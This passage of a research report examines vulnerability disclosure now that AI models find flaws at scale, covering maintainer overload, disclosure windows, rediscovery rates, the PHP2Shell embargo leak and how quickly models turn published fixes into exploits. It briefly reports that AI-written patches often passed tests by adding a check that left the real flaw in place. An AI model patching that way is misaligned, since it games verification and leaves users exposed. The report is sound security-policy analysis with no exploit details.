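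Google's Chrome team is faster. In 2026 its median time to handle reports from outsiders was 36 to 45 days, and 16 to 26 days for reports that name an AI system. The team may have handled these reports sooner because they were clearer, or because the flaws were more urgent or easier to fix.

These medians are less reassuring than they look. They include only fixed flaws, so they can stay steady while unfixed reports pile up at volunteer projects. If a maintainer fixes 25 of 100 reports in 30 days each and never gets to the rest, the median time to fix is 30 days. The Zero Day Initiative sample also contains no report that credits an AI system.

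### The burden on volunteers

The curl project has changed its rules three times in 2026 to cope with reports. Lbath and colleagues note that Daniel Stenberg announced the end of curl's bug bounty in January, after a year in which only about 5% of reports had been valid. Without payments, people have less reason to submit worthless reports in the hope that one earns a bounty.

The reports then improved in quality but kept coming. In June, curl announced that it would stop accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Since 26 October, it has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of what the project, as quoted by Cornelißen, called an "avalanche". Handling minor flaws in public spares the maintainers a lot of private coordination, but it shows attackers a few small flaws before they are fixed.

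*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that maintainers no longer owe reporters a quick answer. Valsorda used to lead the security team for the Go programming language and told new members that vulnerability reports, unlike ordinary requests, always deserved one, because reporters offered a rare insight and kept it secret while the team worked on a fix. Now maintainers and attackers can both get similar findings from a model, so the insight and the secrecy are both worth less. Valsorda argues that the judgment to tell which findings are real is what's scarce, and that a stranger's report doesn't provide it.

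The argument is convincing for a bare list of model findings, but weaker for a report with a working demonstration and a tested patch, which leave the maintainer less to judge. The argument also depends on maintainers being able to run a strong model themselves and having time to read the results, and many volunteers don't have that time. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders spend more on review and patches than on further findings. Nobody has tested that advice, but it fits the evidence on where reports stall.

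### Patches written by AI

Sending a patch with each report could save maintainers a lot of work if the patch is right. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password manager company 1Password, found that AI models' patches are often wrong. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex vulnerabilities. In some runs the model wrote a single patch, in others it could revise its work after automatic checks, and in others it explored the code freely. The researchers also varied how accurate and complete the model's information was.

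A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the program's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate. Many patches blocked only some of those ways, or passed the tests by adding a check that didn't remove the cause. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, or to add or hide vulnerabilities, than to fix them.

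That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The test used six flaws chosen for their difficulty, so it provides little evidence about routine ones. The results also include runs in which the model had poor information. The researchers revised the report in November, and its new title limits the claim to "complex, novel vulnerabilities".

OpenAI's results look far better, but they are based on rollbacks, which usually happen because a fix visibly broke something. Lbath and colleagues report that users of OpenAI's Defense Factory, an automated repair system for selected partners, later rolled back only 0.53% of its fixes. A patch that leaves one route open for attackers could stay in place for years, and it would count as a success by OpenAI's measure but a failure by 1Password's. The figure also excludes patches that the system discarded because they failed its own checks.

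An older study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes written by people didn't completely remove the vulnerability. That rate is a fairer standard for AI patches than perfection, though nobody has compared AI and human patches on the same flaws.

Lbath and colleagues report that Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, and that maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet. That merge rate is much higher than the programme's overall fix rate of 24%. The programme led to 506 fixes in total, so it can have submitted at most about 730 patches, and roughly two thirds of its reports must have arrived without one. Adding patches to those reports might well raise the fix rate, unless the programme had already chosen the easiest flaws to patch.

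Each patch still needs a reviewer who knows the code. On a benchmark of real fixes, an AI reviewer agreed with careful human review 85% of the time, so it would misjudge about one patch in seven.

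## Setting the disclosure deadline

By November 2026, maintainers had not fixed most of the flaws that AI developers had reported to open-source projects. For each one, the finder has to decide how long to keep the details secret. A long disclosure window gives the maintainer time to write and test a fix, but it gives other people time to find the flaw and attack users who don't know about it. A short window puts more pressure on slow maintainers, but if the fix isn't ready in time, the finder publishes a flaw that every user still has.

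Pressure from a deadline works best on a company that could fix the flaw sooner by moving paid staff onto it, and much less well on a project whose two volunteers are already working through other reports.

### The established windows

Google Project Zero still gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw. For example, its public tracker lists flaws that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Since 2021, the team has also waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing details. Willis (2021), of Project Zero, acknowledged that quick publication might help opportunistic attackers, but argued that the technical details help defenders more.

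Since July 2025 the team has also published a short notice within a week of each report. The notice gives the maintainer's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Schneier on Security, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). Willis (2025) attributes the change to an "upstream patch gap", the time between a maintainer having a fix and the companies that build on its code shipping it to users. A phone maker that sees a notice about a library it uses can ask what is coming. Attackers can also use the notice to learn which product to search. That risk has probably grown now that a model can do the searching, though a product entry such as Apple's "Image Frameworks" still covers a lot of code.

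The Zero Day Initiative gives companies 120 days to fix a flaw, and Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a fix was just under that limit in most years. Companies may be using most of the time they get, in which case a shorter deadline would bring faster fixes. But if the work takes that long, a shorter deadline would mainly expose more unfixed flaws. The medians alone don't show which explanation is right.

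Some newer policies are stricter. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, generally publishes security flaws in publicly available systems within 60 days of telling the developer. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows more time if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort. A 60-day deadline is easier to meet for an AI service that runs on the developer's own servers than for software that millions of people have to update.

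### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

A 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, estimated that others find 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. They studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had built from flaws it kept secret. In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a much higher estimate of 15% to 20% a year. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL and counted those that two or more people had reported independently.

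The two studies measured different things. RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it missed attackers who found the same flaw and kept it secret. People who build exploits may also prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. By contrast, many people search the same browser and phone code and report what they find.

An annual rate can be converted into the chance of rediscovery during a disclosure window. If p is the chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year, and that chance is spread evenly over time, the chance of rediscovery within t days is

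1 − (1 − p)^(t/365)

The table applies this formula to the older estimates and to two assumed rates, 50% and 90%. Nobody has measured either rate. They illustrate what would happen if AI models made rediscovery common.

| Annual rate | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
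| 50% (assumed) | 5.5% | 8.2% | 15.7% |
| 90% (assumed) | 17.2% | 24.7% | 43.3% |

At the older rates, waiting 90 days adds little risk for any one flaw, but the risk adds up for a finder with thousands. Someone who holds 5,000 flaws for 90 days should expect other people to find about 72 of them at RAND's rate and more than 2,000 at the assumed rate of 90%.

The assumption that rediscoveries are spread evenly over time doesn't fit the Android data from Herr and colleagues well. Other people had found 20% of the Android flaws within 90 days but only a little over 21% within 120 days, where the formula would predict about 26%. One likely reason is that some flaws are easy to find, so several people report them within weeks, while others stay hidden for years. Rediscoveries also drop off after a fix, because few people report a flaw that the maintainer has already repaired. If rediscoveries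 come early, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 prevents fewer of them than the table suggests.

### Rediscovery since AI models joined the search

Nobody has published an annual rediscovery rate for flaws found with AI. Anthropic reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, but gives no figure. The other evidence is maintainers' accounts, one benchmark and a few cases.

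Lang (2026), an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, wrote in April that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while those flaws were still under embargo. The Linux kernel's security team has also received duplicate reports, often several on a single day. Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October in which three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks.

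One participant in the mailing-list discussion that Stanley began had reported "a dozen or so" flaws to a major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. This is weak evidence against frequent rediscovery, because if there were 12 reports, the true duplicate rate could still be as high as 26%, by the method used earlier for the cyber ranges.

The same participant argued more convincingly that duplicate reports help maintainers decide what to fix first. A flaw that two people have found is probably easier to find than most, so a third person may soon find it too. Finders could therefore set a long deadline at first and shorten it if a second report arrives.

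*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models weaker than the leading ones could find real flaws that AI systems had already discovered. Together, the models found most of these flaws, but no single run did. Repeated runs helped, and spreading the same number of runs across different models helped more, because the models missed different flaws. A group of people using different models should therefore find more flaws than any one of them would alone. But the test supplied the files that contained the flaws, so it doesn't show how soon someone would look in those files without being told to.

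The number of people searching has also grown. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 people and groups credited in CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and first-time finders received 70% of the credits. Records naming a finder roughly doubled, so the number of finders per flaw rose by only about a quarter. That increase is far too small to raise the annual rate from 5.7% to 90%, but the records omit people who found a flaw second and got no credit, and attackers who never reported what they found.

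A usable rediscovery rate would require maintainers to record the date of every independent report of the same flaw. Anthropic could publish such figures for its own reports. The 1,654 duplicates in its ledger don't help, because in each case Anthropic itself found the same flaw twice.

### Anthropic's shorter windows

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would shorten its disclosure windows for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027.

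| Rule | Until 31 December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Window for high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Window for all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait between a fix and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Time without a reply before asking a coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Window for a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

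Flaws reported earlier keep their old deadlines. A maintainer who learns of a severe flaw on 31 December has until 31 March to fix it. If the maintainer learns of it on 1 January, the deadline is 31 January.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. When one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and models can now help write fixes. Maintainers' accounts support the first reason. The second is weaker, because a maintainer still has to review and test a patch, and 1Password found that models' patches for complex flaws often failed.

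Under the policy, Anthropic will agree on a separate timeline with the maintainer if the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. The new windows also don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. This exception could cover many reports, since 63% of those Anthropic had sent by 2 November had not gone through an outside firm.

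A higher rediscovery rate doesn't by itself justify a shorter window, because only a fix removes the danger. Suppose that under a 90-day deadline, a maintainer would fix a certain flaw on day 60. Under a 30-day deadline, the maintainer either hurries and finishes on day 30, or doesn't, and the finder publishes the unfixed flaw. If q is the chance that the maintainer hurries, the shorter deadline makes it less likely that outsiders learn of the flaw before the fix only if

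q > (1 − p)^(30/365)

The shorter deadline would reduce this risk only if q, the share of such maintainers who could meet that deadline, were above 99.5% at RAND's rediscovery rate. Even at the assumed rate of 90% within a year, q would have to be above 83%, or about five in six.

This comparison somewhat understates the benefits of short deadlines. It counts a published flaw as no better than one that an attacker holds in secret, although publication lets users turn off the affected feature or watch for attacks. It also leaves out maintainers who would act only when a deadline forced them to. But it shows that Anthropic's change depends heavily on how fast maintainers can work. Even Chrome's paid team typically took more than 30 days to handle outside reports in 2026, though it was faster with those naming an AI system. Maintainers may also handle severe flaws faster, because they tend to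 fix them first.

Anthropic has not always kept to its existing deadline. It gave maintainers another 30 days for severe flaws that were already overdue for publication. The extension may have been right for users of the affected software, but maintainers who see a finder let deadlines pass have less reason to hurry to meet the next one.

### Linux treats flaws found with AI as public

The Linux kernel's developers have gone further and dropped the disclosure window for flaws found with AI. In *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) proposed wording in May that Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, approved the next morning. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to "treat it as public", even if they have good reasons to think nobody else knows about it.

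Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the rule by calling such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret". According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, private reporting also kept finders from seeing one another's reports, so maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes they had merged weeks earlier.

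Under the rule, finders should say publicly that they have a reproducer, a test that triggers the bug, but give it only to maintainers who ask for it. Keeping the reproducer private makes an attacker's work a little harder, though less so now that models can build exploits from limited information.

For flaws that do stay private, the kernel team sets no deadline for the fix. Once a fix is ready, the team will delay its release for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only so that companies can test the fix and prepare to distribute it. This limits how long others can ask the maintainer to wait, whereas Project Zero's deadline runs from the report and puts pressure on the maintainer to produce a fix.

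The Linux rule suits flaws that any public model can find, but it doesn't distinguish them from flaws that took a restricted model or an expensive search to find. Publishing the second kind could reveal flaws that attackers would not have found for months. The rule also gives finders who want an embargo a reason not to mention that they used AI. It would work less well for a small library than it does for Linux, which has thousands of developers who can respond to a public report.

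Stanley was "sorely tempted" in April to adopt the same assumption and stop using embargoes for flaws found with language models.

### curl handles minor flaws in the open

curl's rule of 26 October, under which finders report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, divides reports by severity rather than by how the finder made the discovery. High and critical ones stay private until a release contains the fix. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that more than 90% of reports in recent years turned out to be below high severity, so the change moves nearly all of them into public view.

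Stenberg doesn't expect handling reports in public to reduce the work each one takes, but he hopes more people will share that work. Whenever curl announced new flaws and their fixes, researchers using AI searched the code for similar mistakes and gaps in the fixes. A public process lets them do this before the release. Companies that distribute curl can also follow the fixes as they happen.

Stenberg admits that attackers get slightly longer to use a minor flaw. A finder might also post a severe flaw publicly by mistake. Stenberg considers this unlikely because finders almost never understate a problem, and anyone in doubt can still report privately.

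For severe flaws, curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has the project tell Linux distributors about the flaw no more than seven days before a release and make the fix visible no more than 48 hours before it.

The first large test of the rule came within two weeks, with the 45 reports from OSS Scanner. Stenberg posted them all publicly over several days. He wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that other people would probably have found the same flaws if Anthropic hadn't. By 18 November, 13 days after the reports arrived, the project had dealt with 30 of the 41 real bugs. Most projects handle bulk reports much more slowly, but curl has unusually active maintainers, and one case doesn't show that openness was the reason for the speed.

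*Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) urges other projects to copy curl. Under an embargo, developers can't use their public code repository or its automated tests, and can't ask the wider community to review the fix. They also have to keep track of who knows what about each flaw. Large companies have whole teams for this and still make mistakes, so it is a lot to ask of volunteers who receive many reports a month. Bressers admits that the benefits of public handling are speculation based on experience.

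curl and Anthropic use severity in opposite ways. curl publishes minor flaws immediately because attackers can do little with them. Anthropic gives severe flaws the shorter window because a severe flaw does the most damage if an attacker finds it while users are unaware. Both choices make sense, since curl is limiting the harm from publication and Anthropic the harm from secrecy.

### How much secrecy is still worth

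Valsorda makes the most general case against long embargoes, arguing that attackers can get similar findings from a model. Valsorda adds that attackers, like maintainers, probably have trouble sorting the real findings from the false ones.

The case against secrecy is weaker if attackers struggle to tell which of a model's findings are real, because a published report that an expert has confirmed then saves them a lot of work. Keeping a confirmed flaw secret is therefore more useful than keeping a raw list of suspected flaws secret, even if both came from the same model. Valsorda also expected open models to catch up within one to three months, but most measured lags were four months or longer, so an embargo of a month or two can still protect users when only the best models can find a flaw.

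Red Hat defends the older approach. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that disclosure still needs a process based on human judgment and trust, even though AI finds flaws and creates exploits quickly. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) similarly argues that experts still have to confirm each finding, judge its real impact, write a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves, and that coordinating this work requires people who trust one another. Red Hat sells supported versions of Linux, so it benefits from hearing of flaws early enough to have fixes ready for its customers.

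The argument for coordination is strong, but secrecy may not hold. Even if everyone who shares an embargo can be trusted, an outsider can find the flaw independently, as Lang reported from inside Red Hat. Independent discovery may also make coordination more important. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more disclosures that involve several finders and companies, because people using AI are auditing the same basic code. Those finders will need to agree on a disclosure date, and the shortest deadline among them will usually set it.

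### What the law requires

Most disclosure windows are voluntary, but some governments require companies to report flaws to the authorities much sooner. These rules apply mainly to the product's maker rather than to whoever found the flaw.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, imposes reporting duties from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product has to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A flaw that a model has found but nobody is exploiting doesn't trigger these deadlines. Volunteers who give software away generally fall outside the Act, while organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties than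 manufacturers.

China's rules, in force since September 2021, are much broader. A company that learns of a flaw in its network product has two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. Finders may not publish details before a fix unless they have consulted the product's maker and reported to the ministry. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

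These rules affect AI developers in both countries. If Anthropic reports a flaw to a Chinese manufacturer, the Chinese government should learn of it within two days, long before most fixes are ready. A Chinese developer such as Z.ai can report a flaw to a foreign maintainer, but it can't freely make the threat that Project Zero's method relies on, which is to publish on day 90 if the maintainer does nothing.

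Reporting an unfixed flaw to a government means more people know about it. Governments can use the information to warn operators of important systems, but their intelligence services also use such flaws for spying. The EU limits this risk by requiring reports only when attackers already know about the flaw.

### Flaws that no deadline fits

Disclosure deadlines are based on the assumption that someone can ship a fix, but the developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Transluce's policy therefore allows it to withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for such models.

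Weaknesses in cryptography are a more serious case. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

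No single maintainer can fix such a weakness by correcting a program's code, as they could with an ordinary bug. The weakness is in the mathematics, so it affects every program that uses the method, even those coded correctly. The method itself has to be replaced in browsers, servers, bank systems and devices that may be decades old. Both companies had planned to spend several years on this in their own systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems earlier. Even though they have plenty of money and engineers, their schedule is still much longer than 90 days.

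The US standards institute NIST has already published standards for a replacement, post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and was designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the new weaknesses don't affect these standards. Users can therefore protect themselves without knowing what the weaknesses are, which removes one of the usual reasons for publishing details.

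Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They announced that the weaknesses exist but are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Their statement gives no date for publishing either. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

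Withholding the methods is reasonable while so many systems remain exposed, but even the announcement carries some risk, because other researchers, including hostile ones, learn from it that there is something to find and that AI models can find it. The companies evidently thought the warning was worth that risk. They point out that laboratories outside the United States also do such research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

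It is unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, two teams found the same undisclosed weaknesses within months of each other, and a third could find them long before most organisations have replaced their cryptography.

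## Protecting users when word of a flaw or its fix gets out early

An embargo protects users only while everyone who knows of the flaw keeps quiet and nobody else finds it. In October 2026, an embargo on two critical flaws in PHP failed two days before the planned release of the fix. By some estimates, PHP runs more than 70% of all websites.

### The PHP flaws

The flaws could let someone run code on a web server without logging in. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

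The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a developer fixing a problem from an outside audit saw signs of one flaw in 2024, before AI models noticed it. Nobody could find a practical way to attack it. Every repair the security team considered had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the repair stalled repeatedly over several months. The foundation calls this a "structural failure" and says the team has begun deciding by majority.

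In August, Calif, a security company auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to show that an attack was possible. The work sped up after that, and the fix became the top priority for the foundation's security staff.

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August 2026 | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI reports the same underlying flaw |
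| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports its own findings |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further ways to attack the flaw |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The numbers of the two CVE records begin to circulate online, and PHP moves the release from 22 to 21 October |
| Half an hour after PHP's announcement | Calif posts a video of a working attack by mistake |
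| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a company that distributes open-source software, ships the fix early |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the fixed versions |

The fix came 71 days after Calif's report, well within the usual 90-day deadline. Under the 30-day window that Anthropic will use for severe flaws from January, the deadline would have been 10 September unless Anthropic had agreed to an exception.

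The reports from Calif and OpenAI are weak evidence of independent rediscovery, because both had access to OpenAI's models and worked within the same programme. Wiz's report is stronger evidence that an outsider could find the flaws during the embargo.

### Attempted and successful attacks

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first known attempt to exploit PHP2Shell, the nickname for the two flaws, came four days before the fix. The attempt also came three days before the CVE numbers leaked, so the attacker must have found the flaw independently or heard about it privately. There is no public evidence of which.

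Attempts then increased rapidly, reaching the millions by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). But one machine can make thousands of attempts, so this doesn't show how many attackers there were. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports requests from only nine source addresses in 48 hours on a much smaller set of decoy servers, with one address sending 269 requests. The earliest request that looked like an attack arrived about 16 hours before the fix.

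Most of these figures don't show whether the attacks worked. OffSeq's decoys only record requests, so nobody can break into them. Fadilpašić's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) describes attackers as having "limited success". By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, meaning successful attacks on many real systems. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* makes the same distinction in its headline. Arghire's report of "mass activity" soon after the release is consistent with this if it refers to attempts.

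Real victims became known two days later, when Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, entered a network linked to the US government, and hit targets in four countries. The breach was serious, but 24 devices is a tiny number for software that runs most of the web.

The flaws also disrupted sites that nobody had attacked. Governments across Europe took servers offline, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that website operators around the world, including media organisations, did the same as a precaution. These shutdowns may have prevented some attacks, so the low number of known victims doesn't show that the danger was small.

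### What went wrong

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies, led by OpenAI, with PHP's maintainers in charge of the fix and its release. Cloudflare and other partners helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says AI found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates support this, since Calif's report came 67 days before the first recorded attack attempt. But a person had noticed the underlying problem two years earlier, and an attacker who used it quietly might have left no record.

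Moussouris gives more attention to the leak. In 2008 Moussouris helped Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, coordinate the repair of a flaw in the system that turns website names into network addresses. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until people had installed the fix, and it was hard to work out the flaw from the fix. Details of the flaw still came out 13 days after the fix was released. Moussouris sees the same problems in the PHP case and thinks they are worse now because the research community is too large for a polite request to work.

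*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the process as in some ways a model of cooperation until it broke down at the end, and both accounts are compatible with that view. Cooperation got the flaw fixed after two years of delay, but it also meant that many people knew about an unfixed flaw in most of the world's websites.

Chainguard's early release led to the sharpest dispute. The company had received the fix under embargo so that it could prepare its own packages. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, decided to ship them more than six hours before the planned release because attackers were already using the flaws. He later apologised for the added stress on PHP's maintainers. The PHP Foundation called the early release a unilateral break of the embargo and said its team had found no working public exploit.

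Both sides could be right about the facts, because attackers can use an exploit without publishing it. Amazon's record of 17 October gives Lorenc's reason some support, although an attempt doesn't show that the exploit worked. The early packages protected Chainguard's customers but let anyone who could download them study the fix before other users received it. An embargo agreement should therefore state what evidence of an attack ends the embargo and who decides.

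### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a process for handling critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm and fix | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and write and test a fix |
| 2. Prepare defences | Selected distributors, hosting companies and security companies adapt the fix or build temporary protections |
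| 3. Tell governments | Responders bring in national cybersecurity agencies and other officials |
| 4. Widen the circle | Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators |
| 5. Release and support | After the fix ships, responders publish guidance and help operators install it |

OpenAI would choose which organisations get early access based on how many others each one protects, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation would receive only what its job requires, and the maintainers would have the final decision. The group would reconsider the release date if the flaw leaked, if attackers began using it, if a public patch revealed it, or if slow repairs increased the danger.

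The main difficulty is in the second and fourth stages. Suppose each organisation told the secret has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With n organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% for ten organisations, 39% for fifty and 63% for a hundred. The 1% is only an illustration, but the risk grows with each organisation told, so it makes sense to favour those that protect many others. Telling one network company that can shield millions of sites adds far less risk than telling a thousand site owners separately.

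The first stage includes asking advanced models to find similar flaws and ways around the fix. PHP's later problems show how much this testing matters. A related flaw became public two days after the October release, and PHP was still preparing a fix for it on 19 November, 27 days later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That day, the project released fixes for seven critical flaws, including one that resulted from an incomplete repair in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, another flaw reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

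A longer embargo might have given PHP's developers time to find these flaws, but attack attempts had already begun. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long disclosure windows should be and how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak. It has also asked whether governments or operators should ever use a vulnerability to repair systems that they own or may legally manage but can no longer log in to.

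### Why a rumour gives away more than it used to

Rumours of a flaw used to be of little use to most attackers. Someone who heard that PHP had a severe flaw still had to read a lot of difficult code to find it, and few people had the skill and time. An AI model can now do much of that reading.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, described such a case in August. Someone began probing for a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web programs, about ten minutes after the fix became public. Madhavapeddy then found that AI agents could locate the flaw from only a rough idea of what it was. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the conclusion that "just the *rumour* of a security issue" seems to be enough. Simon Willison, a software developer, said this seems incompatible with how open-source projects use embargoes.

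In a similar case, Lorenc says, a researcher mentioned a coming PHP flaw, and Chainguard's team used one of the leading models to find the same flaws that night.

Both reports come from skilled programmers, and neither is a controlled test. Madhavapeddy already knew that the flaw was real and could recognise a correct answer. The probes after ten minutes could have come from someone who had heard of the flaw before the fix. But hints probably do help models in general, because they reduce false alarms.

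In the earlier example of one flaw among 10,000 functions, a model that wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions produces about 100 false alarms. If a rumour narrows the search to 200 functions, the model produces only about two, and the chance that a flagged function is the flawed one rises from 1% to 33%. The searcher can also run the model 50 times on the smaller area with the computing power needed for one full search, and has reason to keep trying after a failed attempt because they know the flaw exists.

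PHP's emergency announcement on 20 October gave operators time to prepare, but it also confirmed to attackers that the leaked numbers were significant. Publishing it was still reasonable, since the numbers were already circulating and operators had to be ready to update the next day.

### From a public fix to an exploit

A public fix reveals much more than a rumour because it shows which lines of code changed. Users stay exposed until they install the fix, a period known as the patch gap.

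Two studies tested how well AI models can use that information. Lbath and colleagues report that in Anthropic's June 2026 study, Mythos Preview turned published fixes into exploits for browser engines within hours. In Epoch AI's October study, GLM-5.3 attacked six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each one came out.

The second result matters more for most users, since anyone can download GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's test also used only what an attacker could have known at the time. But both studies concern browsers, so they don't show how quickly a model could attack other software. They also don't show what happens to users, because browsers usually update themselves. An equally fast exploit would be more dangerous against an office server that its owner updates twice a year.

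### Are attacks coming sooner?

If attackers were widely using this ability, attacks should start sooner after a flaw becomes public. The records Lbath and colleagues collected provide mixed evidence of this. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

| Measure | Earlier | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from CVE record to CISA listing | 2 to 5 days each year, 2022 to 2025 | 2 to 5 days, 2026 |
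| Share of CISA's entries listed on or before the day of the record | 24% to 30% each year, 2022 to 2025 | 24% to 30%, 2026 |
| Median time from CVE record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 days, 2020 to 2025 | 5 days, 2026 |
| Mean time from fix to first observed attack (Mandiant) | 63 days, 2018 to 2019; 5 days, 2023 | −7 days, 2025 |

VulnCheck also found no change in the share of flaws that attackers had exploited by the day of disclosure.

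The security company Mandiant's figure of −7 days means that, on average, attacks began a week before the fix. It doesn't contradict CISA's figures, partly because a few very early attacks can greatly lower a mean while barely changing a median. If attackers use nine flaws 3 days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean is −7 days but the median is 3. Most of the fall in Mandiant's figure happened by 2023, before AI models were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so AI can't explain it.

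CISA's figures are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. A median of two to five days leaves little room for attacks to speed up. The median covers only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their records, so it leaves out attacks that took longer to discover. The 2026 figure covers only records published up to mid-July, a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so it can't show what attackers did with that model.

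Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for these records. Defenders may be keeping up with more severe flaws at the same pace as before. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI models widely, or may be using them in ways the catalogues don't record.

The second reading has somewhat more support, because defenders in general show little sign of having become faster. The median time from a private report to a fix has barely changed. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the known exploited flaws in 2025. If many attackers had been turning fixes into exploits within hours, the damage should have been easier to see. Some attackers do use AI. A September report by Gambit Security, which Lbath and colleagues also cite, describes AI agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers at $25 a target. But no source attributes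 a measurable share of all break-ins to AI.

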